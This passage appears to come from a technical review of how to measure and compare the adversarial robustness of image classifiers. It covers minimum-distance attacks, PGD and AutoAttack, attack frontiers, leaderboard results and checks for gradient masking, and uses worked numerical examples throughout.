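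Under this scoring, some comparisons reversed. EfficientNetV2 led SigLIP2 by 87.07% to 85.82% on the original labels but trailed by 88.23% to 88.43%, effectively a tie, on the new ones. The corrected labels are also open to dispute. Guo compared them with an earlier relabelling, and the two agreed on whether the original label was right for only 86% of pictures. A difference of about one percentage point on ImageNet is therefore weak evidence unless it holds under different labels.

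### Whether clean and robust accuracy rise together

Even with these repairs, clean accuracy doesn't measure how a model performs on perturbed inputs. It could still be a rough guide to robustness if the two rose and fell together, but whether they do depends on which models are compared.

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares the clean accuracy of 186 models from the RobustBench leaderboard, all trained to resist perturbations, with that of undefended models. The last column below covers the 90 models for which Bunzel found a published result for an undefended network with exactly the same architecture.

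| Benchmark and budget | Mean clean accuracy, all defended models | Mean clean accuracy, ten most robust | Mean gap to undefended network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 87.49% | 93.65% | −7.9 points |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 91.79% | 93.80% | −4.0 points |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 66.61% | 74.87% | −14.0 points |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 73.12% | 77.94% | −8.5 points |

Among defended models, the most robust also have above-average clean accuracy. But defended models have much lower clean accuracy on average than undefended models of the same design. Both patterns can hold because the defence lowers clean accuracy, while some other changes improve both robustness and clean accuracy. For example, Croce and colleagues note that extra training data gives a clear advantage on both.

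Bunzel took the results for undefended models from earlier publications instead of training new networks, so differences in training methods may account for some of the gap. The newest model in the comparison dates from 2024. The top of the RobustBench leaderboard has changed slowly, and it lists a 2023 model as the leader on CIFAR-100, with 75.22% accuracy on clean data and 42.66% under the strongest known attack.

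Other comparisons across models give no simple rule. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, attacked 36 vision models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. On average, the attack success rate was 3.2% lower for each tenfold increase in training data and 13.4% lower for each tenfold increase in model size. Some models trained on carefully selected data, such as DINOv2, beat others trained on far more. The last result is encouraging for sanitization, but the models also differed in architecture and training method. *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports that the correlation between a model's benchmark scores and its robust accuracy varies widely across benchmarks and sometimes changes considerably as the perturbation budget grows.

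Experiments that change only one thing about training are more relevant to sanitization than leaderboards. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) describes one that trained networks on a mixture of clean and attacked CIFAR-10 pictures, then gave the clean ones more weight. Clean accuracy rose from 92.08% to 92.77% for a ResNet-18 and from 94.19% to 94.56% for the larger WideResNet-28-10. Accuracy under attack at 8/255 rose from 43.45% to 44.85% for the ResNet-18 but fell from 48.27% to 46.63% for the WideResNet-28-10. Both changes under attack are close to the margin of error of about 1.4 points for an unpaired comparison on 10,000 pictures, so even their direction is uncertain.

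## The smallest perturbation an attack can find

Clean accuracy does not measure how far an attacker must move an input before the model misclassifies it. For a linear classifier, a short formula gives that distance exactly. Large neural networks have no such formula, so researchers estimate the distance with attacks, some of which apply the linear formula repeatedly.

### The exact distance for a linear classifier

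A two-class linear classifier computes a score, w·x + b, by multiplying each input value by a weight, adding up the products and adding a constant b. It chooses one class when the score is positive and the other when it is negative, so its boundary lies where the score is zero. The distance from x to the boundary is

|w·x + b| / ‖w‖′,

where ‖w‖′ is the size of the weights under the dual of the norm that measures the perturbation. The ℓ2 norm is its own dual, and ℓ1 and ℓ∞ are each other's. The formula holds because a change δ can shift the score by at most ‖δ‖ × ‖w‖′, and the best-aimed change of that size achieves the full shift.

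Take w = (3, 4), b = 0 and x = (1, 1), which gives a score of 7.

| Norm of the perturbation | Dual norm of w | Distance | A nearest point on the boundary |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ℓ2 | 5 | 1.4 | (0.16, −0.12) |
| ℓ∞ | 7 | 1.0 | (0, 0) |
| ℓ1 | 4 | 1.75 | (1, −0.75) |

The smallest ℓ∞ perturbation changes both values by the full amount, while the smallest ℓ1 perturbation changes only the second value, which has the larger weight.

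The formula does not account for limits on valid inputs. If both values had to stay between 0 and 1, the only valid point on the boundary would be (0, 0), and the distances would be 1.41 under ℓ2, 1 under ℓ∞ and 2 under ℓ1.

Doubling w and b doubles the score but doesn't move the boundary, so every distance to the boundary stays the same. A sanitized model that gives its answers higher scores is therefore not necessarily more robust.

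With more than two classes, each rival class has its own boundary. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) calculates the distance to each boundary and takes the smallest. The class with the nearest boundary may not be the one with the second-highest score. For example, the model's answer might lead class A by 2 points and class B by 3. If a perturbation of size 1 can close the gap by 1 point for A and 3 points for B, then reaching A's boundary takes a perturbation of size 2, while reaching B's takes one of size 1.

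### How three attacks search a neural network

DeepFool treats the network as linear around the current picture, using the gradients of the class scores as weights. It moves the picture just far enough to reach the nearest class boundary under that approximation. The real boundary is usually somewhere else, so the attack recomputes the gradients at the new point and steps again until the predicted class changes. It also enlarges the total change by 2% to make sure the picture crosses the boundary.

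The method is fast, taking about a tenth of a second per picture on a small MNIST network, but Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues acknowledge that it may not find the smallest perturbation. They also show how much the choice of attack affects a comparison. They measured two CIFAR-10 networks with three attacks and averaged the distances, each divided by the size of the picture. One network was about 30% more robust than the other under DeepFool, 8% under a single-step gradient-sign attack and 60% under an older, slower search.

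Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, search for a small change and a wrong answer at the same time. For a chosen wrong class t, their ℓ2 attack minimizes

‖δ‖² + c × g(x + δ),

where g is the amount by which the highest-scoring other class leads t, or zero once t is ahead. The constant c sets how much the wrong answer matters relative to the size of the change. On MNIST, the attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1. With c above 1 it always succeeded, but with larger changes than necessary. The attack therefore searches for the smallest c that works. In their tests, Carlini and Wagner tried 20 values of c for each picture and took 10,000 gradient steps for each value.

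The attack keeps the picture valid by writing each colour value as ½(tanh(u) + 1), which always lies between 0 and 1, and adjusting u. The search can stop at a change that is smaller than similar ones but not the smallest overall, so Carlini and Wagner suggest starting it from several random points.

The measured distance also depends on the target class. On one MNIST network, the average distance was 1.94 for the easiest wrong class, 3.47 for a random one and 6.03 for the hardest. These differences are far larger than the rise from 2.1 to 2.63 in the 2018 experiment by Liu and colleagues, who did not state how they chose their targets.

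The Fast Minimum-Norm attack, or FMN, avoids the search over c. Pintor, Brendel and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints*, have it adjust a radius ε and a perturbation δ in turn:

1. If the attack has not yet found an error, it sets ε to the current size of δ plus the linear formula's estimate of the remaining distance.
2. If the current picture fools the model, it shrinks ε by a small fraction, and never leaves it above the smallest successful size so far.
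3. If the current picture does not fool the model but an earlier one did, it enlarges ε by a small fraction.
4. It then moves δ a step in the direction that most reduces the correct class's lead, pulls δ back inside the radius if necessary and clips any invalid colour values.

The attack moves the picture back and forth across the boundary in smaller and smaller steps, then returns the smallest change that worked. On the linear example above, the first ℓ2 radius would be 1.4, the exact distance to the boundary.

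FMN is still used, and Scionis and colleagues borrow its radius rule for their attack, APGD_min. APGD_min adapts Auto-Projected Gradient Descent (APGD), a strong attack designed for a fixed perturbation budget. At set checkpoints, it halves its step size and restarts from the best adversarial picture so far.

### Why the result is only an upper bound

The distance any attack finds is an upper bound on the true smallest distance, and it may be far too high. Suppose the correct class's lead shrinks steadily to the left of a picture and reaches zero after 3 units. To the right, the lead first grows, then falls to zero after 1 unit. An attack that follows the gradient goes left and returns 3, three times the true distance. An attack that starts at a random point to the right of where the lead peaks might find the shorter route.

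Exact methods can measure this gap on small networks. *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* (2023) compares the distances found by a group of strong attacks with those found by an exact solver on MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks. The two sets of distances had a strong linear correlation for every architecture and training method tested. The paper suggests using this relationship to correct the attacks' overestimates.

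Some training methods interfere with the attack itself, so an attack can overestimate one model's distances by a larger proportion than the other's and make the comparison misleading. Defensive distillation, which trains a second network on the softened outputs of a first, cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner then found adversarial perturbations for every picture they tried on distilled networks. The earlier attacks had greatly overestimated the robustness of these networks, so they could not fairly compare them with undistilled ones.

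### Mean, median and curve

Another invented example shows how the usual summaries relate to the robustness curve. Suppose five pictures have distances of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0 for an unsanitized model, and 0, 0.1, 0.3, 1.2 and 1.9, in the same order, for its sanitized replacement. These are their robustness curves:

| Perturbation budget | Unsanitized robust accuracy | Sanitized robust accuracy |
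| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 up to 0.1 | 100% | 80% |
| 0.1 up to 0.2 | 100% | 60% |
| 0.2 up to 0.3 | 80% | 60% |
| 0.3 up to 0.4 | 80% | 40% |
| 0.4 up to 0.6 | 60% | 40% |
| 0.6 up to 0.8 | 40% | 40% |
| 0.8 up to 1.0 | 20% | 40% |
| 1.0 up to 1.2 | 0% | 40% |
| 1.2 up to 1.9 | 0% | 20% |

At a budget of 0.5, the unsanitized model scores 60% and the sanitized model 40%. At 1.1, the sanitized model scores 40% and the unsanitized model 0%. The sanitized model has the higher mean distance (0.7 against 0.6), but the unsanitized model has the higher median (0.6 against 0.3).

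The mean distance equals the area under the robustness curve. A picture with distance d stays correctly classified at every budget below d, so among five pictures it adds a strip of length d and height 1/5 to the area. For the sanitized model, adding up the steps of the curve gives

0.1 × 80% + 0.2 × 60% + 0.9 × 40% + 0.7 × 20% = 0.7.

The mean therefore gives equal weight to every budget, however large, so a few very robust pictures can decide the comparison. If the sanitized model's distance for the last picture were 1.3 instead of 1.9, its mean would fall to 0.58, below the unsanitized model's. Such changes don't affect the median, but it gives only the budget at which half the pictures fail. Comparing the models picture by picture shows that sanitization made three of the five pictures easier to attack and two harder, which neither the mean nor the median shows.

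McCoppin and colleagues cut their score off at a minimum accuracy, and this score can rank the models differently than the mean does. With a minimum of 50%, the unsanitized model in the example scores 0.48 and the sanitized one 0.20.

The cut-off also affects how real models rank. McCoppin and colleagues tested ResNet-50 networks adversarially trained on CIFAR-10 with different perturbation budgets. With a minimum accuracy of 70%, the network trained with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 scored higher than those trained with larger budgets. They note that an older measure, the area between the curve and the accuracy of random guessing, would give the networks trained with larger budgets higher scores, because it also counts gains at accuracies too low to be useful.

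Leaving out the sanitized model's one initial error would raise its mean from 0.7 to 0.875 and its lead over the unsanitized model from 17% to 46%. DeepFool's definition includes such errors but doesn't count them as 0. It measures the change needed to alter the model's answer, right or wrong, so a confident mistake can have a large distance.

### How close attacks come to the best known result

In *AttackBench*, Cinà and colleagues tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks on nine models, five for CIFAR-10 and four for ImageNet. They allowed each attack 2,000 queries per picture. A query is one pass through the network, forwards to compute its answer or backwards to compute a gradient.

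Because the true smallest distances are unknown, they kept the smallest distance that any attack had found for each picture. Scionis and colleagues call the resulting robustness curve the attack frontier. An attack's optimality compares its own curve with the frontier:

optimality = (B − A) / (B − F).

A is the area under the attack's curve and F is the area under the frontier, both measured up to the budget where the frontier reaches zero. B is the area that would be under the attack's curve if the attack never succeeded, which equals that budget multiplied by clean accuracy.

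Suppose the sanitized distances in the example are the frontier, and another attack returns 0, 0.1, 0.4, 1.5 and 2.5 for the same pictures. The frontier reaches zero at 1.9, so B = 0.8 × 1.9 = 1.52 and F = 0.70. The last picture's distance is capped at 1.9, which makes A = 0.78. The attack's optimality is (1.52 − 0.78) / (1.52 − 0.70) = 0.74 / 0.82, or about 90%.

On CIFAR-10, the best attack for each norm had an average optimality between 92.9% and 98.4%. No attack reached 100% on either dataset, so even the best ones missed some smaller perturbations that others found. DeepFool was among the worst, with 41% under ℓ2 in one software library and 32% in another. It stops at the first error it finds, and the version that scored 41% used only about 500 of its 2,000 queries. The Carlini–Wagner attack did not make the top five under ℓ2, but the limit of 2,000 queries allowed it only a small fraction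 of the 200,000 gradient steps per picture used in its original tests.

The same attack can perform very differently in different libraries. Under ℓ1 on CIFAR-10, the original code for APGD had an optimality of 90.9%, while the version in the Art library had 26%. Art started the attack from five random points instead of one, and the extra runs used up the queries before the attack could try smaller budgets. On ImageNet under ℓ2, the original code had an optimality of 36.2%, while another library's version, which used a different loss function by default, had 95.9%. A comparison between a sanitized and an unsanitized model should therefore use the same code and settings for both, and report them along with the attack's name.

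Even then, the attack may work better on one of the two models. A high average optimality does not rule this out, so researchers should run several attacks on both models and report how far each attack falls short of the frontier on each model.

### Combining attacks

Since different attacks do best on different pictures, Scionis and colleagues run several and keep the smallest distance for each picture. They divide a fixed number of queries among seven attacks. Most of the attacks can start from several random points, and all can aim at particular wrong classes. Their method starts with no attacks and repeatedly adds whichever block of queries raises average optimality most per query. The resulting combinations use up to 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 queries per picture, and each extends the one before.

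They chose the combinations using 17 defended models and tested them on 13 others, eight for CIFAR-10 and five for ImageNet, with 1,000 pictures per model. They compared the results with AutoAttack, the standard set of four attacks for testing at a fixed perturbation budget. This is how the 12,000-query combinations did on the 13 held-out models:

| Norm | Models with optimality at least as high as AutoAttack's | Models with accuracy at least as low at AutoAttack's usual budget | Average difference in that accuracy |
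| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ℓ1 | 13 | 10 | 0.6 points lower |
| ℓ2 | 12 | 13 | 1.5 points lower |
| ℓ∞ | 10 | 5 | 0.2 points higher |

The new method's advantage is clearest under ℓ2. For one ImageNet model at AutoAttack's usual ℓ2 budget, AutoAttack left 20.3% of pictures correctly classified and the new combination left 15.5%; lower accuracy means a stronger attack. Under ℓ∞, AutoAttack remains slightly stronger at its usual budgets. The comparison of optimality is only approximate, because Scionis and colleagues measured AutoAttack at ten budgets per model and joined the points with straight lines.

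More queries helped most under ℓ1, where average optimality on the held-out models rose from 97.8% with 4,000 queries to 98.9% with 12,000. Under ℓ∞ it rose only from 99.3% to 99.6%.

### Ranking the models

Scionis and colleagues also rank the models. For each picture, they take the largest distance that any model in the group achieves, and they call the resulting curve the defence frontier. A model's Defence Optimality Index is the area under its curve divided by the area under the frontier. If the two models in the five-picture example were the whole group, the frontier distances would be 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 1.2 and 1.9, with a mean of 0.86. The index would be 70% for the unsanitized model and 81% for the sanitized one.

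Researchers who use the index don't have to choose a single perturbation budget, but the index weights every budget equally. Every model in the group has the same denominator, so the index ranks models in the same order as their mean distances, with initial errors counted as 0. It therefore ranks the sanitized model in the example higher, even though that model is less robust at every budget below 0.6.

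Two of the CIFAR-10 models show the same conflict. At an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, a model trained only against ℓ∞ perturbations classified 70.3% of pictures correctly, and one trained against ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ perturbations classified 58.9% correctly. At larger budgets the order reversed, and the second model had a slightly higher index, 60.4% against 59.5%.

Such shifts were common among the CIFAR-10 models, and all ten ImageNet models moved by at least two places as the ℓ∞ budget varied. Changing the norm also had large effects. The CIFAR-10 model with the highest index under ℓ∞ ranked 13th under ℓ0, 14th under ℓ1 and 16th under ℓ2.

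### What the frontier cannot guarantee

An optimality of 99% means that an attack came close to the best result in the pool. It doesn't account for perturbations that every attack in the pool missed. For one ImageNet model under ℓ∞, AutoAttack left 32.2% of 1,000 pictures correctly classified, and the 12,000-query combination left 33.1%. AutoAttack therefore found successful perturbations within the budget for at least nine pictures where the combination found none.

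Adding similar attacks may not help. Pintor and colleagues observe that most attacks are variations on one technique and tend to fail together. Scionis and colleagues pooled only attacks that follow gradients, and they acknowledge that the pool cannot faithfully evaluate models whose defence hides or disrupts gradients. All 30 of their models were trained to resist perturbations. A model that has only been sanitized may respond differently, so good results on the held-out models don't show how close the combinations would come on a sanitized one.

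The same limit applies to a shortcut that Scionis and colleagues propose for comparing a new model with an established one. They run the full combination of attacks on the established model but only the 4,000-query version on the new one. If the new model's curve is lower at every budget, they reject it, since further queries cannot raise its curve. This saves two thirds of the queries on the new model. But the established model's curve is also only an upper bound. The shortcut therefore correctly predicts the result of running the full combination on both models, but it doesn't prove which one is more robust.

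### What a distance leaves out

A distance depends on the scale of the inputs as well as the norm. Carlini and Wagner use colour values from 0 to 1, and on a scale from 0 to 255 every ℓ2 distance would be 255 times as large. The same change to each value also gives a larger ℓ2 distance in a larger picture. Shifting every value by 0.01 gives a distance of about 0.55 for a CIFAR-10 picture with 3,072 values and about 3.9 for an ImageNet picture with 150,528.

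Sanitization can accidentally change the scale on which perturbations are measured. Many training programs rescale inputs using the average and spread of the training set, and removing examples changes both. Measuring perturbations in the original colour values keeps the two models comparable.

Some measures divide the size of each perturbation by the size of the input. One is "empirical robustness", which Holistic AI's *Metrics*, part of a software toolkit's documentation, defines as the average of these ratios over successful attacks only. Suppose an attack fools one model on 1 picture out of 100, with a relative change of 0.05, and another on all 100, with relative changes of 0.10. The second model scores twice as high, although it failed on every picture. A model that the attack never fools scores 0, the lowest possible score.

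Leaving out failed attacks distorts ordinary averages as well. Carlini and Wagner compared versions of their attack on the hardest target classes. One version had an average distance of 2.93 but succeeded on only 18% of the pictures, while another had an average of 6.03 and succeeded on all of them. In the five-picture example, if an attack failed on the sanitized model's most robust picture, the average of the other four would be 0.4, making the sanitized model appear less robust than the unsanitized one. Counting the failure as a distance larger than any other would leave the median at 0.3.

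An attack with no limit on the size of its changes can always succeed on a model that gives more than one answer, because it could replace the picture with one from another class. If an unlimited search fails, something is therefore wrong with the attack.

Distance measures also match human perception poorly. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) tested people on small changes to pictures and found that no norm of the pixel changes matched what people noticed. Several alternatives, including a common measure of structural similarity, did no better.

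A small change can even alter what a picture shows. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) tested deliberate changes of this kind on 40 people. For 55 of 100 pictures made with an ℓ0 attack, at least 70% of the people agreed on a new label. Models that were more robust to ordinary adversarial perturbations tended to agree with people less often on the pictures that people relabelled. These models kept their old answers after the right answer had changed, which a distance measure counts as robustness.

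One remedy is to stop the curve at a budget too small to change the content of the pictures. The right cut-off depends on the data, as *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* shows for perturbation budgets in general. If both curves in the five-picture example stop at 1.0, the area is 0.6 for the unsanitized model and 0.48 for the sanitized one. The sanitized model has the larger area only if the cut-off is above 1.4.

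## Accuracy under attacks of a fixed size

Many published comparisons measure accuracy at a single perturbation budget rather than estimating the whole robustness curve. Researchers attack every test input within that budget and report the share that the model still classifies correctly. This share is an upper bound on the model's robust accuracy at that budget, and how close it comes to the true value depends on the attack.

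### Projected gradient descent

The usual starting point is projected gradient descent, or PGD. It looks for a change within the budget that makes the model's loss as large as possible. The loss measures how badly the model's output fits the correct label. The common choice, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives the correct class. Under the ℓ∞ norm, PGD works as follows:

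1. It starts from a random point within ε of the original picture.
2. It computes the gradient of the loss, which shows whether raising or lowering each colour value would increase the loss.
3. It moves every value by a fixed step α in the direction that increases the loss.
4. It pulls back any value that is now more than ε from the original or outside the permitted range.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 a set number of times.

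In symbols, one round is

x(t+1) = Π( x(t) + α × sign(∇L(x(t), y)) ),

where L is the loss, ∇L is its gradient and Π is the pulling back in step 4, called projection.

Suppose ε is 8/255, α is 2/255 and a colour value starts at 100 on a scale from 0 to 255. The value must stay between 92 and 108. If the random start puts it at 103 and the gradient keeps pointing upwards, it moves to 105, then 107, then 109, which the projection cuts to 108. The gradient-sign attack that Liu and colleagues used in 2018 works the same way from step 2 onwards.

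A search from one starting point can get stuck, so researchers usually search from several. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, used 20 steps of size ε/4 from each of three random starts, and counted a picture as correct only if the model got it right after all three searches. Carlini and colleagues report that at least ten starts have worked well.

They also suggest doubling the number of steps to see whether the attack succeeds more often. If it does, the original number was too small. On CIFAR-10 or ImageNet at 8/255, gradient-based attacks usually converge within 100 to 1,000 steps, though attacks on some models have needed a million. Few real attackers could run 100 steps but not 1,000, so there is little reason to stop early.

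### AutoAttack's four parts

The result of PGD depends on the step size, the loss and the starting points. AutoAttack, which Croce and colleagues use for the RobustBench leaderboard, removes most of these choices by running four attacks with fixed settings:

- **APGD-CE** is a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. It uses the cross-entropy loss.
- **APGD-T** runs the same kind of search towards particular wrong classes, using a loss called the difference of logits ratio.
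- **FAB-T** also aims at particular wrong classes, but looks for the smallest perturbation that works.
- **Square Attack** uses no gradients. It tries random changes and keeps those that bring the model closer to an error.

The second loss, the difference of logits ratio, avoids a problem with the first, cross-entropy. Multiplying all of a model's class scores by 10 changes none of its answers, so it leaves robustness unchanged, but it can make the cross-entropy gradient round to zero. If the correct class leads by 20, the gradient contains a factor of about 2 × 10⁻⁹, which 32-bit arithmetic can represent. Multiplying the scores by 10 raises the lead to 200 and shrinks the factor to about 10⁻⁸⁷, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero, so PGD has no gradient to use. The difference of logits ratio divides one difference between scores by another, so the multiplication cancels out.

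Each attack runs only on the pictures that the model still classifies correctly after the earlier attacks. Croce and colleagues demonstrate this on 50 CIFAR-10 pictures with a shortened version of AutoAttack. The model classified 46 of the pictures correctly before any attack. APGD-CE fooled it on 19 of these, leaving 27, and an untargeted attack with the second loss fooled it on one more. That left 26 of the 50 correct, or 52%, compared with 58% after a basic PGD attack. The model's AutoAttack score on the full test set is higher (59.53%) because a sample of 50 has a margin of error of about ±14 points.

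The model gets credit only for pictures that survive every attack, because an attacker needs only one perturbation that works. If s(x, a) is 1 when the model is right on input x after attack a, and 0 when it is wrong, then

accuracy under attack = the average over x of the smallest s(x, a).

Computing the model's accuracy under each attack and reporting the lowest can give a much higher figure than scoring each picture by its worst result. If two attacks each fool the model on a different half of the pictures, its accuracy is 50% under either attack alone, but 0% if a picture counts as correct only when the model withstands both. Carlini and colleagues add that scoring each picture by its worst result avoids the unhelpful finding that one model does better against one attack and a second model against another.

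### The leading models

First place on RobustBench's main CIFAR-10 leaderboard, with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, belongs to a large network from Bartoldson and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. The package that Croce and colleagues maintain lists these results:

| Rank | Network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
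| 1 | WideResNet-94-16 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| 2 | MeanSparse WideResNet-94-16 | 93.60% | 73.10% |
| 3 | WideResNet-82-8 | 93.11% | 71.59% |
| 4 | RaWideResNet-70-16 | 93.27% | 71.07% |
| 5 | WideResNet-70-16 | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| 76 | Undefended WideResNet-28-10 | 94.78% | 0.00% |

The top five date from 2023 and 2024. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) also ranks the same WideResNet-94-16 first, but Bunzel ranks the MeanSparse network first, at 75.28%. If that figure and the package's 73.10% describe the same network, the lower one is the better estimate, because both are upper bounds on the network's accuracy under attack.

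Two networks on the list come from a 2024 paper on filtering data for adversarial training. The better one, a WideResNet-34-20, ranks 37th, with 58.09% accuracy under attack. It is the best of six networks with that architecture, but its lead of 0.38 points over the next is well within the margin of error of about 1.4 points, and the six networks also differ in their training. The leaderboard therefore provides little evidence about filtering.

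Croce and colleagues exclude models that have zero gradients, contain random elements, or solve an optimization problem each time they classify an input, because standard attacks often fail on such models even when they are not robust. An ordinary network trained on filtered data has none of these features, so AutoAttack is a suitable first test for it. AutoAttack also flags results that may be unreliable, and the leaderboard records a lower accuracy if any other attack produces one.

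A new result is comparable with a leaderboard figure only if both come from the same test. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* used a quarter of the test images and left out the FAB attack, and its accuracies were about 0.5 points higher than the leaderboard's.

### Success rates and ratios

Attack success rates can reverse a comparison based on robust accuracy. Suppose model A has 95% clean accuracy and 50% robust accuracy, and model B has 85% and 48%. Out of 100 pictures:

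| | Model A | Model B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right without an attack | 95 | 85 |
| Right under attack | 50 | 48 |
| Changed from right to wrong | 45 | 37 |
| Success rate among pictures first classified correctly | 47.4% | 43.5% |

Model A is right under attack more often, but model B has the lower success rate. With clean accuracy C and robust accuracy R, the success rate is

(C − R) / C = 1 − R/C.

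This rate can fall if a model misclassifies fragile pictures before anyone attacks them. If model A began to misclassify 20 of its 45 fragile pictures without an attack, its clean accuracy would fall to 75% and its robust accuracy would stay at 50%. The attack success rate would fall from 47.4% to 33.3%, although no picture had become harder to attack. Sanitization could have this effect if it makes the model misclassify hard pictures that it used to get right.

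The ratio R/C has the same weakness. *Addressing Neural Network Robustness with Mixup and Targeted Labeling Adversarial Training* (Laugros, Caplier and Ospici, 2020) uses it as a robustness score, with accuracy under a particular attack in place of R. Laugros et al. warn that a model that guesses at random would score a perfect 1. With ten equally common classes, it would be right on about 10% of both ordinary and attacked pictures, so the ratio would be about 1. They therefore compare scores only between models with similar clean accuracy.

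The formula for the success rate breaks down for the random guesser. It gives 1 − 1 = 0, but if the guesser is shown the pictures it first got right again, it will be wrong 90% of the time. The two figures agree only if every picture the model gets right under attack is one it also got right before the attack. This holds for a deterministic model when the attacker may leave a picture unchanged.

Researchers also define an adversarial example in different ways. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, distinguish three definitions:

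- The model's answer changes.
- The model's answer differs from the correct label of the original picture.
- The model's answer differs from the correct label of the altered picture.

Suppose a model classifies a picture of a dog as a cat, and a small change to the picture switches the label to "dog". The altered picture is an adversarial example under the first definition, even though the label is now correct. Under the second, the original picture already counted as a success for the attacker. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues note that the definitions nearly agree when a model is accurate and changes are small. They differ more for a sanitized model that has lost a lot of clean accuracy.

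### How a weak attack misleads

A table in *Data Quality Matters For Adversarial Training* compares ordinary adversarial training with GAIRAT, a variant that gives more weight to examples that the model struggles to learn under attack. These are the two models' accuracies at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255:

| Attack | Ordinary adversarial training | GAIRAT |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PGD, 10 steps | 52.07% | 59.51% |
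| PGD, 1,000 steps | 51.04% | 59.33% |
| PGD pictures made on another model | 62.24% | 58.06% |
| RayS, which sees only the model's answers | 56.86% | 44.17% |
| Square Attack | 56.19% | 41.98% |
| AutoAttack | 48.12% | 32.34% |

GAIRAT led by 7.4 points under ten-step PGD but trailed by 15.8 under AutoAttack. Running PGD for a hundred times as many steps lowered GAIRAT's score by only 0.18 points, so checking whether PGD had taken enough steps would not have shown that it overestimated the model's robustness. Square Attack did show this, because it fooled the model more often than PGD did even though it has no access to gradients.

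The paper traces the inflated PGD scores to hard training examples. These may lie close to the boundaries between classes and distort the loss around them, which makes it harder for PGD to find adversarial perturbations. Removing such examples narrows the gap between PGD and AutoAttack. PGD alone could therefore overstate the robustness of an unsanitized model and hide a benefit of sanitization.

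The result is specific to the model tested. RobustBench lists another network trained with GAIRAT at 59.64%, far above the 32.34% in this table.

Gradient-free attacks can mislead as well. Torp, Smith and Breuer (2026), in *Reducing Information Dependency Does Not Cause Training Data Privacy*, attacked face-recognition models with defences meant to stop people reconstructing the training photographs. The developers had not designed these defences to resist adversarial perturbations. The table shows accuracy on 1,024 pictures at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.031, or about 8/255, for three ResNet-152 networks:

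| Attack | No defence | MID | NegLS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| APGD-CE | 0% | 0.9% | 78.2% |
| APGD-T | 0% | 0.9% | 0% |
| FAB-T | 0% | 16.9% | 0% |
| Square Attack | 0.2% | 88.8% | 0.4% |
| Worst result for each picture | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The MID defence appears to raise robust accuracy from 0.2% to 88.8% when tested with Square Attack alone, and NegLS appears to raise it from 0% to 78.2% when tested with APGD-CE alone. Neither defended model classified any picture correctly under all four attacks. The MID model still classified about nine pictures correctly under each of the two APGD attacks, but a different attack succeeded on every one of them.

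Random elements in the MID model might explain its results. Carlini and colleagues observe that the models that defeat gradient-free attacks are most often randomized. On a second set of faces, with a much smaller budget of 0.00001, a smaller MID network was right on between 64.4% and 65.1% of pictures under each of four attacks, but on only 46.4% under all four. A partly random model would produce such a drop, because each extra attack gives it another chance to make a mistake.

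A similar problem may affect a result from Laugros and colleagues. One of their defended networks scored 1.00 under a Carlini–Wagner attack, meaning that the attack did not lower its accuracy, but 0.08 under PGD. The two scores are not directly comparable because the attacks used different norms. Still, the Carlini–Wagner search was probably too short, with only 40 steps compared with 10,000 for each setting in the attack's original tests.

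### Checking for gradient masking

Gradient masking can arise by accident. Some networks round their inputs, which makes the gradient zero almost everywhere. Others contain units that have reached their maximum output, so small changes to the input have no effect. Adversarial training against a weak single-step attack can also make a network's gradients misleading near its training images.

Carlini and colleagues describe several checks, based on comparisons whose outcome should be predictable:

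- An attack with many steps should succeed more often than one with a single step.
- A larger budget should never lower the success rate. With colour values from 0 to 1, an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5 is enough to turn any picture plain grey, so no model can do better than guessing.
- A gradient-based attack should beat a gradient-free one, and there should be very few individual pictures on which only the gradient-free attack works.
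- Attacking a model directly should work better than attacking a similar model and reusing the altered pictures.
- Random noise should fool the model less often than a gradient-based attack. Carlini and colleagues suggest trying at least 10,000 random perturbations per picture.

When one of these comparisons goes the wrong way, researchers need to fix the attack before they can rely on its result. The unsanitized model is an obvious source of pictures to reuse against the sanitized one, since the two usually share an architecture and most of their training data. Researchers should also run the checks on the unsanitized model, because an error in its score affects the comparison between the two models just as much.

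Passing every check does not rule out masking. Carlini and colleagues call their list neither necessary nor sufficient, and expect some completely ineffective defences to pass it.

### Adaptive attacks and the record of failed defences

An adaptive attacker works out why the standard attacks might fail on a particular model and changes them accordingly. If a model rounds its inputs, the attacker can keep the rounding when computing the model's answer but ignore it when computing the gradient. If a model adds random noise, the attacker can average the gradient over many draws of the noise.

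A model trained on filtered data often has no such extra component. The attacker then has less to adapt to, but can still try other losses, starting points and target classes. An attacker who knows which training examples the developers removed could also target the classes that lost the most examples. If the developers repaired the model after training, the attacker could use the unrepaired version to create altered pictures.

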